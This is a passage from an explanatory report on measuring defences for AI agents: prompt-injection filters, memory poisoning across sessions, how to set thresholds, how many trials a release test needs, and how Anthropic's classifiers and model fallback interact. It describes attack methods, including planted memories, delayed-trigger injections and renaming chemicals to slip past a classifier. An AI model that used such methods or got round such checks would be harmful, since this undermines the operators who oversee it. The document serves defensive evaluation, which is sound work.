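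The same analysis reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Severity scores depend partly on the assessor's judgment, even when assessors use the same formula.

### Wrongful redaction

A filter that searches for fixed formats will remove some harmless text. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of the ticket number TIC-987-65-4321, which contains the pattern of a US social security number. Redacting a correctly identified phone number can also be an error if the employee asked for it. The test set therefore needs labels for both what each item is and who may receive it.

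Like false alarms on tool calls, wrongful redactions add up over a session. Some make the task fail, so evaluators should measure task completion too. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that redacts memory entries and messages between agents, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Leaks in those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required one agent to pass sensitive data to another.

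### Planted memories

In the first example, the office assistant saved a note about the supplier's "new" bank account. The harm would occur in a later session, so a test for persistence needs at least two sessions, one to plant the memory and another to see whether the agent acts on it.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 attack cases of this kind on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same underlying model. They measured how often the attack got into memory and how often a stored attack changed the agent's behavior in a new session. The last column shows the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types.

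| Agent | Stored in memory | Stored attacks that changed a later session | All attacks that changed a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | 43% |

The rate at which commands are saved to memory can be misleading on its own. Hermes loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model calls a search tool. On OpenClaw, plain commands to remember something were saved 18% of the time, while commands that waited for the user to give a common reply such as "yes" were saved 68% of the time. But the two types changed later sessions at nearly the same overall rate, 8% and 9% respectively.

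Screening memory entries is difficult because a planted memory may contain no instruction. One of Dash and colleagues' examples describes re-entering a password on a particular website as standard procedure. The best of four injection defences caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs but only 42.5% of those without them. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, also splits harmful conclusions into several plausible entries that do harm only when the agent retrieves them together. A filter that judges each entry separately could pass them all.

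The length of the test matters as well. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one instruction in the first session of each run, then had the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. These are the results for five memory systems over 93 runs, with attacks that an automated search had improved for each system:

| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first session | Runs affected later | Later sessions affected |
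|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 66.7% | 29.8% |

A single-session test would have given the agent with Graphiti an attack success rate of 4.3%, although the planted instruction later took effect in 30% of runs. Deleting the original entry may not be enough to remove the instruction. In 63% of the sessions where A-MEM retrieved the planted instruction, at least one of the retrieved entries had picked it up after the first session.

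Testing with an empty memory may make attacks look more persistent than they are in practice. In longer runs with mixed tasks, the planted instruction affected about 15% of later sessions with Letta. This fell to zero when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 48 unrelated conversations. The result was less reassuring for Memora, where the instruction affected only 5% of later sessions but 45% of runs.

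### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has measured an output screen on real traffic. Its constitutional classifiers check conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 more refusals.

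Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the successor on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure came from different traffic and settings. The older design refused 0.073% in their own test, so the successor's refusal rate was about a third lower. Robustness improved more, from 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attack queries to one in about 198,000.

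Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, the refusal rate is effectively an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. It does not measure missed attacks, and an average can hide heavy blocking in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests affected by its safeguards. An August 2026 update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

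Two findings also apply to data filters. The first is that the older design classified answers separately from requests, so attackers could get past it by having the model replace chemical names with innocent words. The successor classifies both together. A data filter similarly needs the request and the recipient as inputs, since a phone number may be fine in one email and a leak in another. The second finding is that a software error in the 2025 tests let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Several phone numbers would fit in that much text, so evaluators should count the data that reached the recipient rather than the data the filter flagged.

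However, the 0.05% figure does not show how often a data filter would interfere. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists hacking techniques, biology and attempts to extract the model's thinking as the areas that model's checks block. It does not list theft of a user's data. Ordinary conversations rarely involve weapons, but the office assistant handles phone numbers and bank details all day, so a data filter would have far more chances to make a mistake.

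## Setting thresholds

The operator of a filter has to choose an operating threshold and acceptance limits. Moving the operating threshold reduces either missed attacks or false alarms but increases the other, so the right value depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An acceptance limit is the value of a metric beyond which the operator stops a release or has to act, such as a maximum rise in the unsafe action rate between two versions of an agent. Acceptance limits are hard to enforce because most tests are too small to show whether an agent exceeds them.

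### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a share b of the items a filter screens are attacks (the base rate). The filter flags a share D of the attacks and a share F of the harmless items, so

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

The office assistant receives ten injections among 100,000 daily tool results. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the opening example, only nine of about 1,009 daily alerts are real, a precision of 0.9%.

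A flag multiplies the odds that an item is an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here that is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so the odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. Raising the detection rate to 100% would improve the odds by only a ninth, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would improve them tenfold. For half of the flagged items to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% at the current detection rate.

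*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about conventional computer networks. In its example, a small office records a million log entries a day, about 20 of them left by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms are still real. The paper also cites studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggest that most of them stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. At the time, nobody had run such an experiment on intrusion detection.

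Shire and Kim calculated how the precision of two of their prompt-injection detectors falls as attacks become rarer. The last row extends their figures to the office assistant's base rate.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision, DeBERTa | Precision, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| 0.01% (calculated) | 0.007 | 0.004 |

Both detectors have F1 scores above 0.98 on the ordinary test set, but 53% of those prompts are attacks.

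How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. An employee who spent two minutes on each of the day's 1,009 alerts would need 34 hours to read them. If the harness only sends flagged results to a slower automatic check, that number is a light load.

### Four rules for an operating threshold

Suppose the office assistant's filter has these error rates at four possible thresholds:

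| Threshold | Attacks detected | Harmless results flagged | False alarms a day | Attacks missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 5% | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.1% | 100 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.01% | 10 | 6 |

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, but that threshold depends on the share of attacks in the test set. If half the items are attacks, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.2, where it reaches 0.97. On the assistant's real traffic, the same threshold has an F1 of 0.004, and F1 is highest at 0.95, where it reaches 0.33. Choosing by F1 is reasonable for comparing detectors on a shared benchmark. It suits a deployed filter only if the test set has the same share of attacks as live traffic and the operator cares about precision and detection equally.

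The threshold with the best F1 can also change when a developer retrains the detector. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times with different random seeds, and the best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance on the test set barely changed, because F1 was nearly flat over much of that range. For two published detectors, the best thresholds were 0.002 and 0.986. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing across detectors, or even across training runs of one detector.

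A cap on the false-alarm rate is more practical. The operator decides, for example, that the filter may flag at most 0.1% of harmless results, and picks the lowest threshold that meets the cap, which is 0.8 in the table. This is the right rule when interruptions to legitimate work are the main constraint, or when the operator knows little about the attacks. It needs only harmless examples, so it also works for detectors built without any attacks, such as Wang and colleagues' probe. However, the rule doesn't guarantee a useful detection rate. With a cap of 0.01%, the assistant's filter would catch only 40% of attacks.

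*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much setting a threshold by a cap on false positives can change the detection rate. An explosive prompt is an injection that waits for a later trigger, such as the user typing "thanks". Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 16.5% of these prompts at its default threshold of 0.5, and 52.7% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless documents.

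A detector can't always be set close to its false-alarm cap. Szczepaniak and colleagues built a detector, DeFuse, and tried to set it to flag 1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. But 4.5% of those results had nearly the maximum score, so no threshold gave a rate close to 1%. They settled for a threshold that flagged 0.1%, and 25.8% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 34.3% without a defence. With a cap of 5%, the attack success rate fell to 3.0%. For the office assistant, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day.

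The rule of least expected cost weighs the two errors directly. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular item is an attack. Flagging the item costs (1 − p)A on average, and passing it costs pM. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs the company €2 of an employee's time. If a tenth of missed injections succeed and each success costs €20,000, a miss costs €2,000 on average. The filter should then flag any email with more than a 2/2,002 (about 0.1%) chance of being an injection, even one that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. A precision of 0.9% may be acceptable when checking an alert costs so little.

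A detector's score rarely equals p. Developers can calibrate the scores so that, for example, 90% of test items scored 0.9 are attacks. But if half of the test items were attacks, a calibrated score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 0.09% in the office assistant's traffic, where attacks are much rarer. The operator can avoid converting scores to probabilities by multiplying the daily error counts in the table by their costs and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. Here the cheapest threshold is 0.5, at €4,000 a day. This rule is the best of the four when the operator can estimate the costs at least roughly and the harness handles flags automatically.

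This approach works less well when people review the flags, because each extra alert takes attention away from the others. The operator should then start from the number of alerts that staff can review properly. If they can review 110 a day, the threshold comes out at 0.8, which produces 107 alerts, about seven of them real attacks. The operator could instead have staff read the 110 highest-scoring results each day, whatever their scores, but an attacker could then send many obvious decoys to push a subtler email off the list.

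*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about human attackers. Acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies. One reason to wait is that signals accumulate. Suppose one in 10,000 senders is an attacker and the filter flags two emails from the same sender. If the filter's errors are independent, the probability that the sender is an attacker rises from 0.9% after the first flag to 45% after the second. In practice the errors will often be related, since an IT department that sends one harmless security notice will send more. Waiting also doesn't help against an attacker who needs only one email.

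### When costs and attack rates are unknown

Under the cost rule, the choice of threshold depends only on the product of the number of attacks and the cost of a miss, which is the daily loss that attacks would cause without a filter. Ten attacks a day at €2,000 each lead to the same threshold as 100 at €200 each. Operators may not know either number, but they only need to estimate the daily loss.

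This table shows the total daily cost for a hundredfold range of that loss, with each false alarm still costing €2:

| Threshold | Loss without a filter: €2,000 | €20,000 | €200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | €10,040 | €10,400 | €14,000 |
| 0.5 | €2,200 | €4,000 | €22,000 |
| 0.8 | €800 | €6,200 | €60,200 |
| 0.95 | €1,220 | €12,020 | €120,020 |

The best threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5 when the loss reaches €9,000 a day, and from 0.5 to 0.2 when it reaches €100,000. An operator who is confident that the loss lies between those figures can choose 0.5 without a more precise estimate. An operator who isn't can look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case extra cost over the best option. Across the three columns, 0.5 costs at most €8,000 a day more than the best option, while 0.8 can cost €46,200 more.

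The detection rates are probably less certain than the costs. If attackers learn to evade the filter, a threshold that flags more still adds the same number of false alarms but catches fewer extra attacks, so the best threshold becomes one that flags less. A fall in detection from 90% to 10% would also matter far more than the choice among thresholds in the table.

### How false alarms compound

The office assistant reads about ten tool results per session. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% per result would interrupt 9.6% of sessions, or about 960 a day. To interrupt at most 1% of sessions, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per result.

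Long documents cause the same problem within a single result. DeFuse scores overlapping windows of 15 words and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. A 2,000-word document with an injection has 402 windows. Szczepaniak and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%, per document. To keep the rate for a document with N windows at α, the rate per window has to be

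1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 1% rate over 402 windows, this is 0.0025%, or one false alarm in about 40,000 windows.

The formula assumes that windows are independent, which seems doubtful because neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words. Still, it fits the measurements well. At a threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 30.6% of harmless 100-word documents, which have 18 windows each. That implies a rate of 2.0% per window, from which the formula predicts the rates for other lengths:

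| Words | Windows | Predicted false-alarm rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 500 | 98 | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| 2,000 | 398 | over 99.9% | 100% |

DeFuse still separated attacks from harmless documents well when the documents were long. At 2,000 words, a threshold strict enough to flag none of the 500 harmless documents caught 96.8% of the attacks. The problem was using one threshold for every length, so Szczepaniak and colleagues recommend adjusting it to document length. An attacker could then pad an email to make the filter apply a stricter threshold. Padding would have gained little in this test, because detection without false alarms was only three points higher for 20-word documents, at 99.8%. But the attacks were not adapted to DeFuse, and Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't hardened against adaptive attackers.

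### Choosing on one dataset and measuring on another

An operator who tries 500 thresholds on a labeled dataset and keeps the one with the best results is choosing partly by luck. The error rates on that dataset will make the threshold look better than it is, so the operator needs to measure them on a second labeled dataset. Akinrele and Gowda kept all three of their unfamiliar test sets out of threshold tuning.

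Strict thresholds are also imprecise because they depend on only a few of the highest-scoring harmless results. Suppose the operator scores 1,000 harmless results and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, to flag 1%. The 95% range for the true false-alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.7%, or 480 to 1,700 false alarms a day for the office assistant. Capping the false-alarm rate at 0.01% with the same relative precision would require 100,000 harmless results.

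The assistant reads 100,000 results in a day, and live traffic is so rarely malicious that an operator can almost treat it as harmless. Ten attacks among those results have little effect on the threshold for a 1% false-positive cap, which depends on the 1,000 highest scores. The threshold for a 0.01% cap depends on only the ten highest scores, and all ten could come from attacks. Somebody has to read those ten results before using them to set the threshold.

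A threshold can also stop working when the agent's tools start returning different kinds of text. Szczepaniak and colleagues set DeFuse's threshold to flag 5% of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. When they cut every document to 100 words, the false-alarm rates on other sources stayed between 3.6% and 8.5%. At full length, the same threshold flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles and 83.9% of government reports. The government reports averaged 1,335 windows, compared with 38 for the emails. If the office assistant's operator connected it to a library of contracts, a threshold set on emails could therefore block most of the contracts.

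Any detector that reads a model's activations, such as Wang and colleagues' probe, must be checked again when the model changes, because the old threshold has no clear meaning for the new model. Changing the settings can matter too. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained a probe called PIShield on text cut off at 256 tokens, then used it on text of up to 4,096 tokens. In a test on short documents, the retrained probe caught 99.2% of explosive prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But on the live agent, 29.2% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 9.7% against the original probe. The researchers attribute the poor result to the mismatch in text length.

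It is sensible to recalibrate the threshold after every change of model, detector or tool, using recent results from the agent itself. Monitoring should cover unplanned changes, such as new habits among the company's suppliers.

### Testing the two-point rule

Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest rejecting a new version of an agent if its unsafe action rate, the share of scenarios with a policy violation, rises by more than two percentage points on any type of attack. Their deployment advice also includes a stricter limit that allows no increase. Their example test budget is 100 trials per type of attack.

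With 100 trials, the two-point rule would block many releases by chance. If the old and new versions both have a true violation rate of 5%, the new version will still show at least three more violations than the old one about 21% of the time. The survey describes seven kinds of entry point for attacks, from prompts to the software supply chain. If the operator tests all seven, an unchanged agent will fail at least one test in about 80% of releases. The rule can also let through real deterioration. A version whose true rate has risen from 5% to 9% on one type of attack has about a one-in-three chance of passing that test.

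Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of trials needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 trials per version, 22 times the 100 in the survey's example. With 100 trials, the test has about 9% power, and the new rate would have to reach roughly 17% for the power to reach 80%. Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and power analyses, which would show that 100 trials are too few to detect such a rise reliably.

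The chance of blocking a true rise also depends on how the operator words the rule. The 80% figure applies if the operator blocks any statistically significant rise, which with 2,200 trials means an observed rise of at least about 1.4 points. If the operator blocks only observed rises above two points, a true rise of exactly two points will pass about half the time, however large the test is.

Other evaluations also have too few cases to detect small differences. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-use agents leak private information, had 117 cases in its main test, enough to detect an 11.7-point difference in the leak rate with 80% power. A smaller test with 50 cases could detect only differences of at least 17.2 points. This was enough for the study's main comparisons, where the differences were very large, but not for checking a two-point limit.

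Rare failures need even larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Eight common safety benchmarks had between 15% and 59% power to detect it.

### Getting more from each trial

An evaluator can reduce the number of trials by measuring the old version's rate once, very precisely, and treating it as fixed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of comparison. The formula requires 185 items to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, and 477 to detect a rise to 8%. For a rise to 7%, it gives about 1,030. A fixed baseline works only if the rest of the test, including the attacker and the grader, has not changed since the baseline was measured.

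Another option is to run each version several times on the same cases. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) artificially made some attacks fail and checked whether statistical tests detected the effect. For an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing one run per version detected a two-point effect 12.8% of the time. Comparing six runs per version, with a separate random key for each case, detected it 74.5% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from doing six times as many runs. All the simulated comparisons also reused the same 12 runs, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

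The separate keys matter because trials in one run may not be independent. When an undefended agent was compared with itself using a single random seed for the whole run, the variance of the attack success rate, averaged over seven agents, was 1.7 times the value expected for independent trials. At that ratio, the number of trials needed would rise from 2,200 to about 3,700. With separate keys, the ratio was 0.9, close to the expected 1.0.

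### Who has to prove what

A rule that blocks only statistically significant rises in attack success rate makes it easier to pass by running fewer trials. A team that runs 20 trials will almost never find a significant rise, so nearly every release will pass. The operator can instead require evidence that the rise is less than two percentage points, so that too few trials count against the release. With about 1,500 trials per version, a release has an 80% chance of passing if both versions have a true rate of 5%, and a 5% chance if the new version is exactly two points worse. Testing all seven types of attack this way takes about 21,000 trials per release, so most operators will have to combine some types or accept a wider limit for the less dangerous ones.

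Testing against an absolute limit can require fewer trials than comparing two versions, because it involves only one version. If the limit is an unsafe action rate of 1%, 299 independent trials without a violation establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same distinction, noting that a test too small to compare two models can still put a useful bound on one.

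A good agent may fail a test that allows no violations. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% is well below the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation. A larger test that allows a few violations is fairer. With about 2,000 trials, this agent would have an 80% chance of passing, while an agent at exactly 1% would have only a 5% chance. The operator has to fix the number of trials in advance, or a team could stop as soon as the results looked good.

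A limit on false alarms can be too strict for any available detector to meet. Shire and Kim set a 10% limit on public security prompts, but the lowest average rate any of their detectors achieved with an F1 of at least 0.95 was 22.6%. They call 10% permissive and do not present it as a deployment requirement. A company whose staff often discuss security would have to accept more false alarms, detect fewer attacks, or use the detector only to add warnings.

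Under a published runtime limit, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. At Anthropic's reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that three particular harmless actions in a row are all denied would be about one in 16 million if the errors were independent. Reaching the limit is therefore much more likely to mean that the agent keeps trying something forbidden or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same harmless action. Either is a good reason to involve a person. But the limit counts only denials, so an attack that the classifier misses never triggers it.

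## Measuring several controls together

Multiplying the miss rates of an agent's input filter and action check gives their combined miss rate only if the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the check. Operators who use both controls often multiply the rates. If each control misses 10% of attacks, they calculate that the two together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%.

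### When miss rates multiply

Suppose an evaluator tests the office assistant with 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are crude and 100 are carefully written. Each control misses 3% of the crude attacks and 73% of the careful ones, which is 100 attacks in all and a miss rate of 10%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both controls miss about 54 attacks, nearly all of them careful ones. The numbers in brackets are what full independence would predict:

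| | Check catches | Check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 854 (810) | 46 (90) | 900 |
| Filter misses | 46 (90) | 54 (10) | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The pair misses 5.4% of attacks, over five times the predicted 1%. In this example, the controls share a weakness against careful writing, but neither interferes with the other. An evaluator who knows only that each control misses 10% of attacks can conclude only that the pair misses between 0% and 10%.

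The exact rule is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses, given that the filter missed)

or 10% × 54% here. To get the second factor, the evaluator has to run the check on the attacks that the filter missed, not on a fresh sample.

Two language models that read the same email probably miss more of the same attacks than a language model and a list of approved bank accounts do, because checking the list doesn't depend on how the email is written. Adaptive attackers increase this overlap by searching for attacks that pass both controls, so miss rates measured separately on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of what such an attacker could achieve.

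### Four runs of the same test

An evaluator can test for independence by running the same scenarios with neither control, with each one alone, and with both. These are two possible sets of results for the office assistant:

| Controls switched on | ASR if independent | ASR with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Filter only | 4% | 4% |
| Action check only | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 1% | 3% |

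The filter alone leaves a fifth of the successful attacks and the check alone leaves a quarter, so if the two worked independently, the attack success rate with both would be 20% × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1%. If the measured rate is 3%, adding the check to the filter removed only a quarter of the remaining successes instead of three quarters. The operator might then decide that the check isn't worth using, especially since false alarms from the two controls add up. Measuring utility in all four runs would show how much the false alarms reduce it.

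Distinguishing 3% from 1% takes about 290 independent attempts in the last run, even if the prediction is exact. An adaptive attacker also has to start a new search for each of the four setups, because attacks developed against the filter alone would make the check seem more effective than it is.

A method that needs only a single run is to have both controls log their verdicts but block nothing. This fills in the two-by-two table directly, but it misses any effect a control has on the agent's later behavior. For example, a warning from the filter might make the model more careful, and a blocked call might lead it to try another approach.

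### Claude's browser agent

Auto mode in the browser combines Anthropic's injection probes with its tool-call classifier. The July 2026 browser test included 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking succeeded in about 406 of 1,290 attempts (31.5%), compared with one of 1,290 (0.08%) with auto mode.

In the July card, Anthropic writes that the two layers "fail independently" because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. The office assistant's filter and check also act at different points, but this doesn't make either pair's errors independent. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 also claims independence, and neither card measures it. Those two cards and the card for Sonnet 5 give no browser result for either layer alone.

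The combined result can't replace the missing runs. If two independent layers each let through one attack in 20, together they would let through one in 400. A single layer that let through one in 400 would produce the same figure even if the other layer contributed nothing.

Results from other tests don't settle the question either. In July, the probes alone cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 to 30% of the number without them in the coding test, and to 72% in the computer-use test. If they also cut attacks to 30% in the browser, the classifier must have missed only about 1% of those that remained, but its lowest published miss rate in Claude Code is about 6%. So either one of the layers did much better in the browser than elsewhere, or each caught what the other missed.

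The missing result for the probes matters to users because Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for this test, always runs the probes, even with auto mode off. Users with auto mode off therefore have only the probes, and the cards don't report a rate for that configuration. They do report a rate for no safeguards, a configuration that doesn't exist in the product.

An earlier Anthropic comparison shows that safeguards can add little protection. An adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the browser 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards therefore reduced successful attacks by only about one in 20. Because the comparison tested each version of the safeguards as a whole package, it doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

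The September test used 110 scenarios, again with ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. For Sonnet 5 this is very weak evidence about auto mode, since only three of the 1,100 attempts had succeeded without it. Anthropic also reused attacks that the red-teamers had developed against the older Opus 4.7. Someone who searched for an attack that passes both layers could succeed more often.

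### A classifier that exposed an older model

Adding a control can also make an agent easier to attack. The classifier meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking diverts some of its requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the September coding test with the earlier Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

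Against the stronger Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, so roughly 89% of the attacks on the requests it answered succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

These comparisons are inconclusive because the classifier diverts requests that look like hacking, not a random sample. An injection that tells a coding agent to upload secret keys is probably more likely to be diverted than one that asks for something that looks harmless, and it may also be more likely to work. The 369 direct answers could therefore have come mostly from scenarios where injections were unlikely to work anyway.

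A better comparison is of the same model with and without the fallback. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic's card for the two gives results for Mythos 5 without a fallback. The other figures without a fallback come from the July card, and those with it come from the September card. All are for the coding test with thinking on.

| Model | Answers from Opus 4.8 | ASR without fallback | ASR with fallback |
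|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.31% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 57% | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Fable 5 (as Mythos 5 without fallback) | 99% | 0.45% | 9.70% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 7.03% | – |

The increase is larger where Opus 4.8 answered more of the requests, and Fable 5 ended up slightly easier to attack than Opus 4.8. The classifier's choice of requests can't explain this, because each rate covers all attempts. Other parts of the setup may have changed between the cards, but Sonnet 5's steady score suggests that the attacker stayed the same, unless Anthropic carried over the old result. On balance, this is good evidence that the fallback caused most of the increase.

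The September browser test shows the same pattern. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 successes. About 17% of the fallback attempts succeeded, compared with about 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

The Gray Swan benchmark showed no such loss. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that fell back from Fable 5.1 (0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 runs that it answered directly (0.07%). A single success is too few to rule out a fourfold difference. The figures for Fable 5 are more informative because 60% of its runs fell back. Attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those runs and 1.43% of the others. The coding test may have given a different result because it used a different kind of attack. The benchmark's attacks transfer between models, while Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, which may resemble Opus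 4.8 more than Fable 5.1.

This doesn't mean Anthropic should remove the classifier, which is meant to prevent misuse by users. Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Opus 5. With the fallback, the system scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 did without it, but Anthropic still considers the combined system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable. A company that mainly fears planted emails might judge the trade-off differently, and it needs the attack success rate for both arrangements to compare them.

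Outsiders can't easily measure those rates because Anthropic now requires external evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on when they test Fable 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the developer interface, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled the fallback. The same model could therefore get different attack success rates depending on how the evaluator reached it.

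### Following an attack through the stages

Switching controls on and off shows how much each contributes. To find out where attacks stop, an evaluator can insert an attack at a chosen point in the agent and check how far it gets. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, describes using this method on AI-Q, NVIDIA's research assistant.

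The method uses two kinds of probe, which are unrelated to Anthropic's detectors. An injection probe inserts an attack at one point in the workflow, and an evaluation probe measures its effect at a later point. The framework treats the risk of the whole system as a combination of the risks in its components, because a small fault in one component can grow as it passes through others.

Ghosh and colleagues also released records of 10,796 complete runs, including the inputs, outputs and tool use at each step. In the security part, 2,600 runs used defences and 2,596 did not. Researchers can use these records to look for the step at which a defence stopped an attack, which a table of success rates would not show. If several defences were always switched on together, researchers can't separate their effects using these records.

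For the office assistant, an evaluator might plant 1,000 emails that ask for a forged payment and count how many attacks survive each stage:

| Stage | Attacks remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | 1,000 | – |
| Input filter passes it | 300 | 30% |
| Model writes the payment call | 60 | 20% |
| Action check allows the call | 12 | 20% |

Multiplying the shares in the table gives the overall rate of 1.2%. This does not require the stages to be independent, because the evaluator measured each share only on attacks that had passed every earlier stage. Halving the share that any one stage lets through would halve the overall rate, provided the additional attacks stopped were typical of those reaching that stage.

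Planting attacks further along gives more data on the later stages, since only 60 of the original 1,000 ever reached the action check. But it changes the mix of attacks. Suppose the evaluator bypasses the filter and puts all 1,000 emails into the model's context, and the model writes the payment call for 100 of them. This rate is 10% instead of 20% because the model ignores most of the crude attacks that the filter would have removed. Multiplying it by the filter's 30% and the check's 20% gives 0.6%, half the true rate. The evaluator can avoid this error by planting only attacks the filter is known to pass.

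The b3 benchmark, which Lakera helped to develop, tests a single stage. It recreates one moment in an agent's work, with the context the model would have at that point, inserts an attack and scores the model's next response. This makes it easier to compare many models on identical situations, because testers don't have to build or run the complete agent. The score covers only the model's susceptibility in that one call. In the office assistant example, it would correspond to the step from 300 attacks to 60, and it would not show that the action check stops most of the rest. Testing a single call also cannot reveal an attack that takes effect several steps later.

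### One score for the whole agent

An evaluator who measures each control, each combination and each stage will have dozens of numbers, and could reasonably reduce them to one score. A company choosing among 100 agents can't study dozens of rates for each, and an operator can follow a single score from one release to the next. A fixed formula also stops vendors from picking whichever metric makes their product look best, and it makes the weight of each metric explicit, so others can dispute it.

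The draft standard by Han and colleagues, published in July 2026, goes in this direction. It defines 55 metrics in four groups and uses the results to assign security ratings that allow comparison between agents:

| Group | Metrics | Example |
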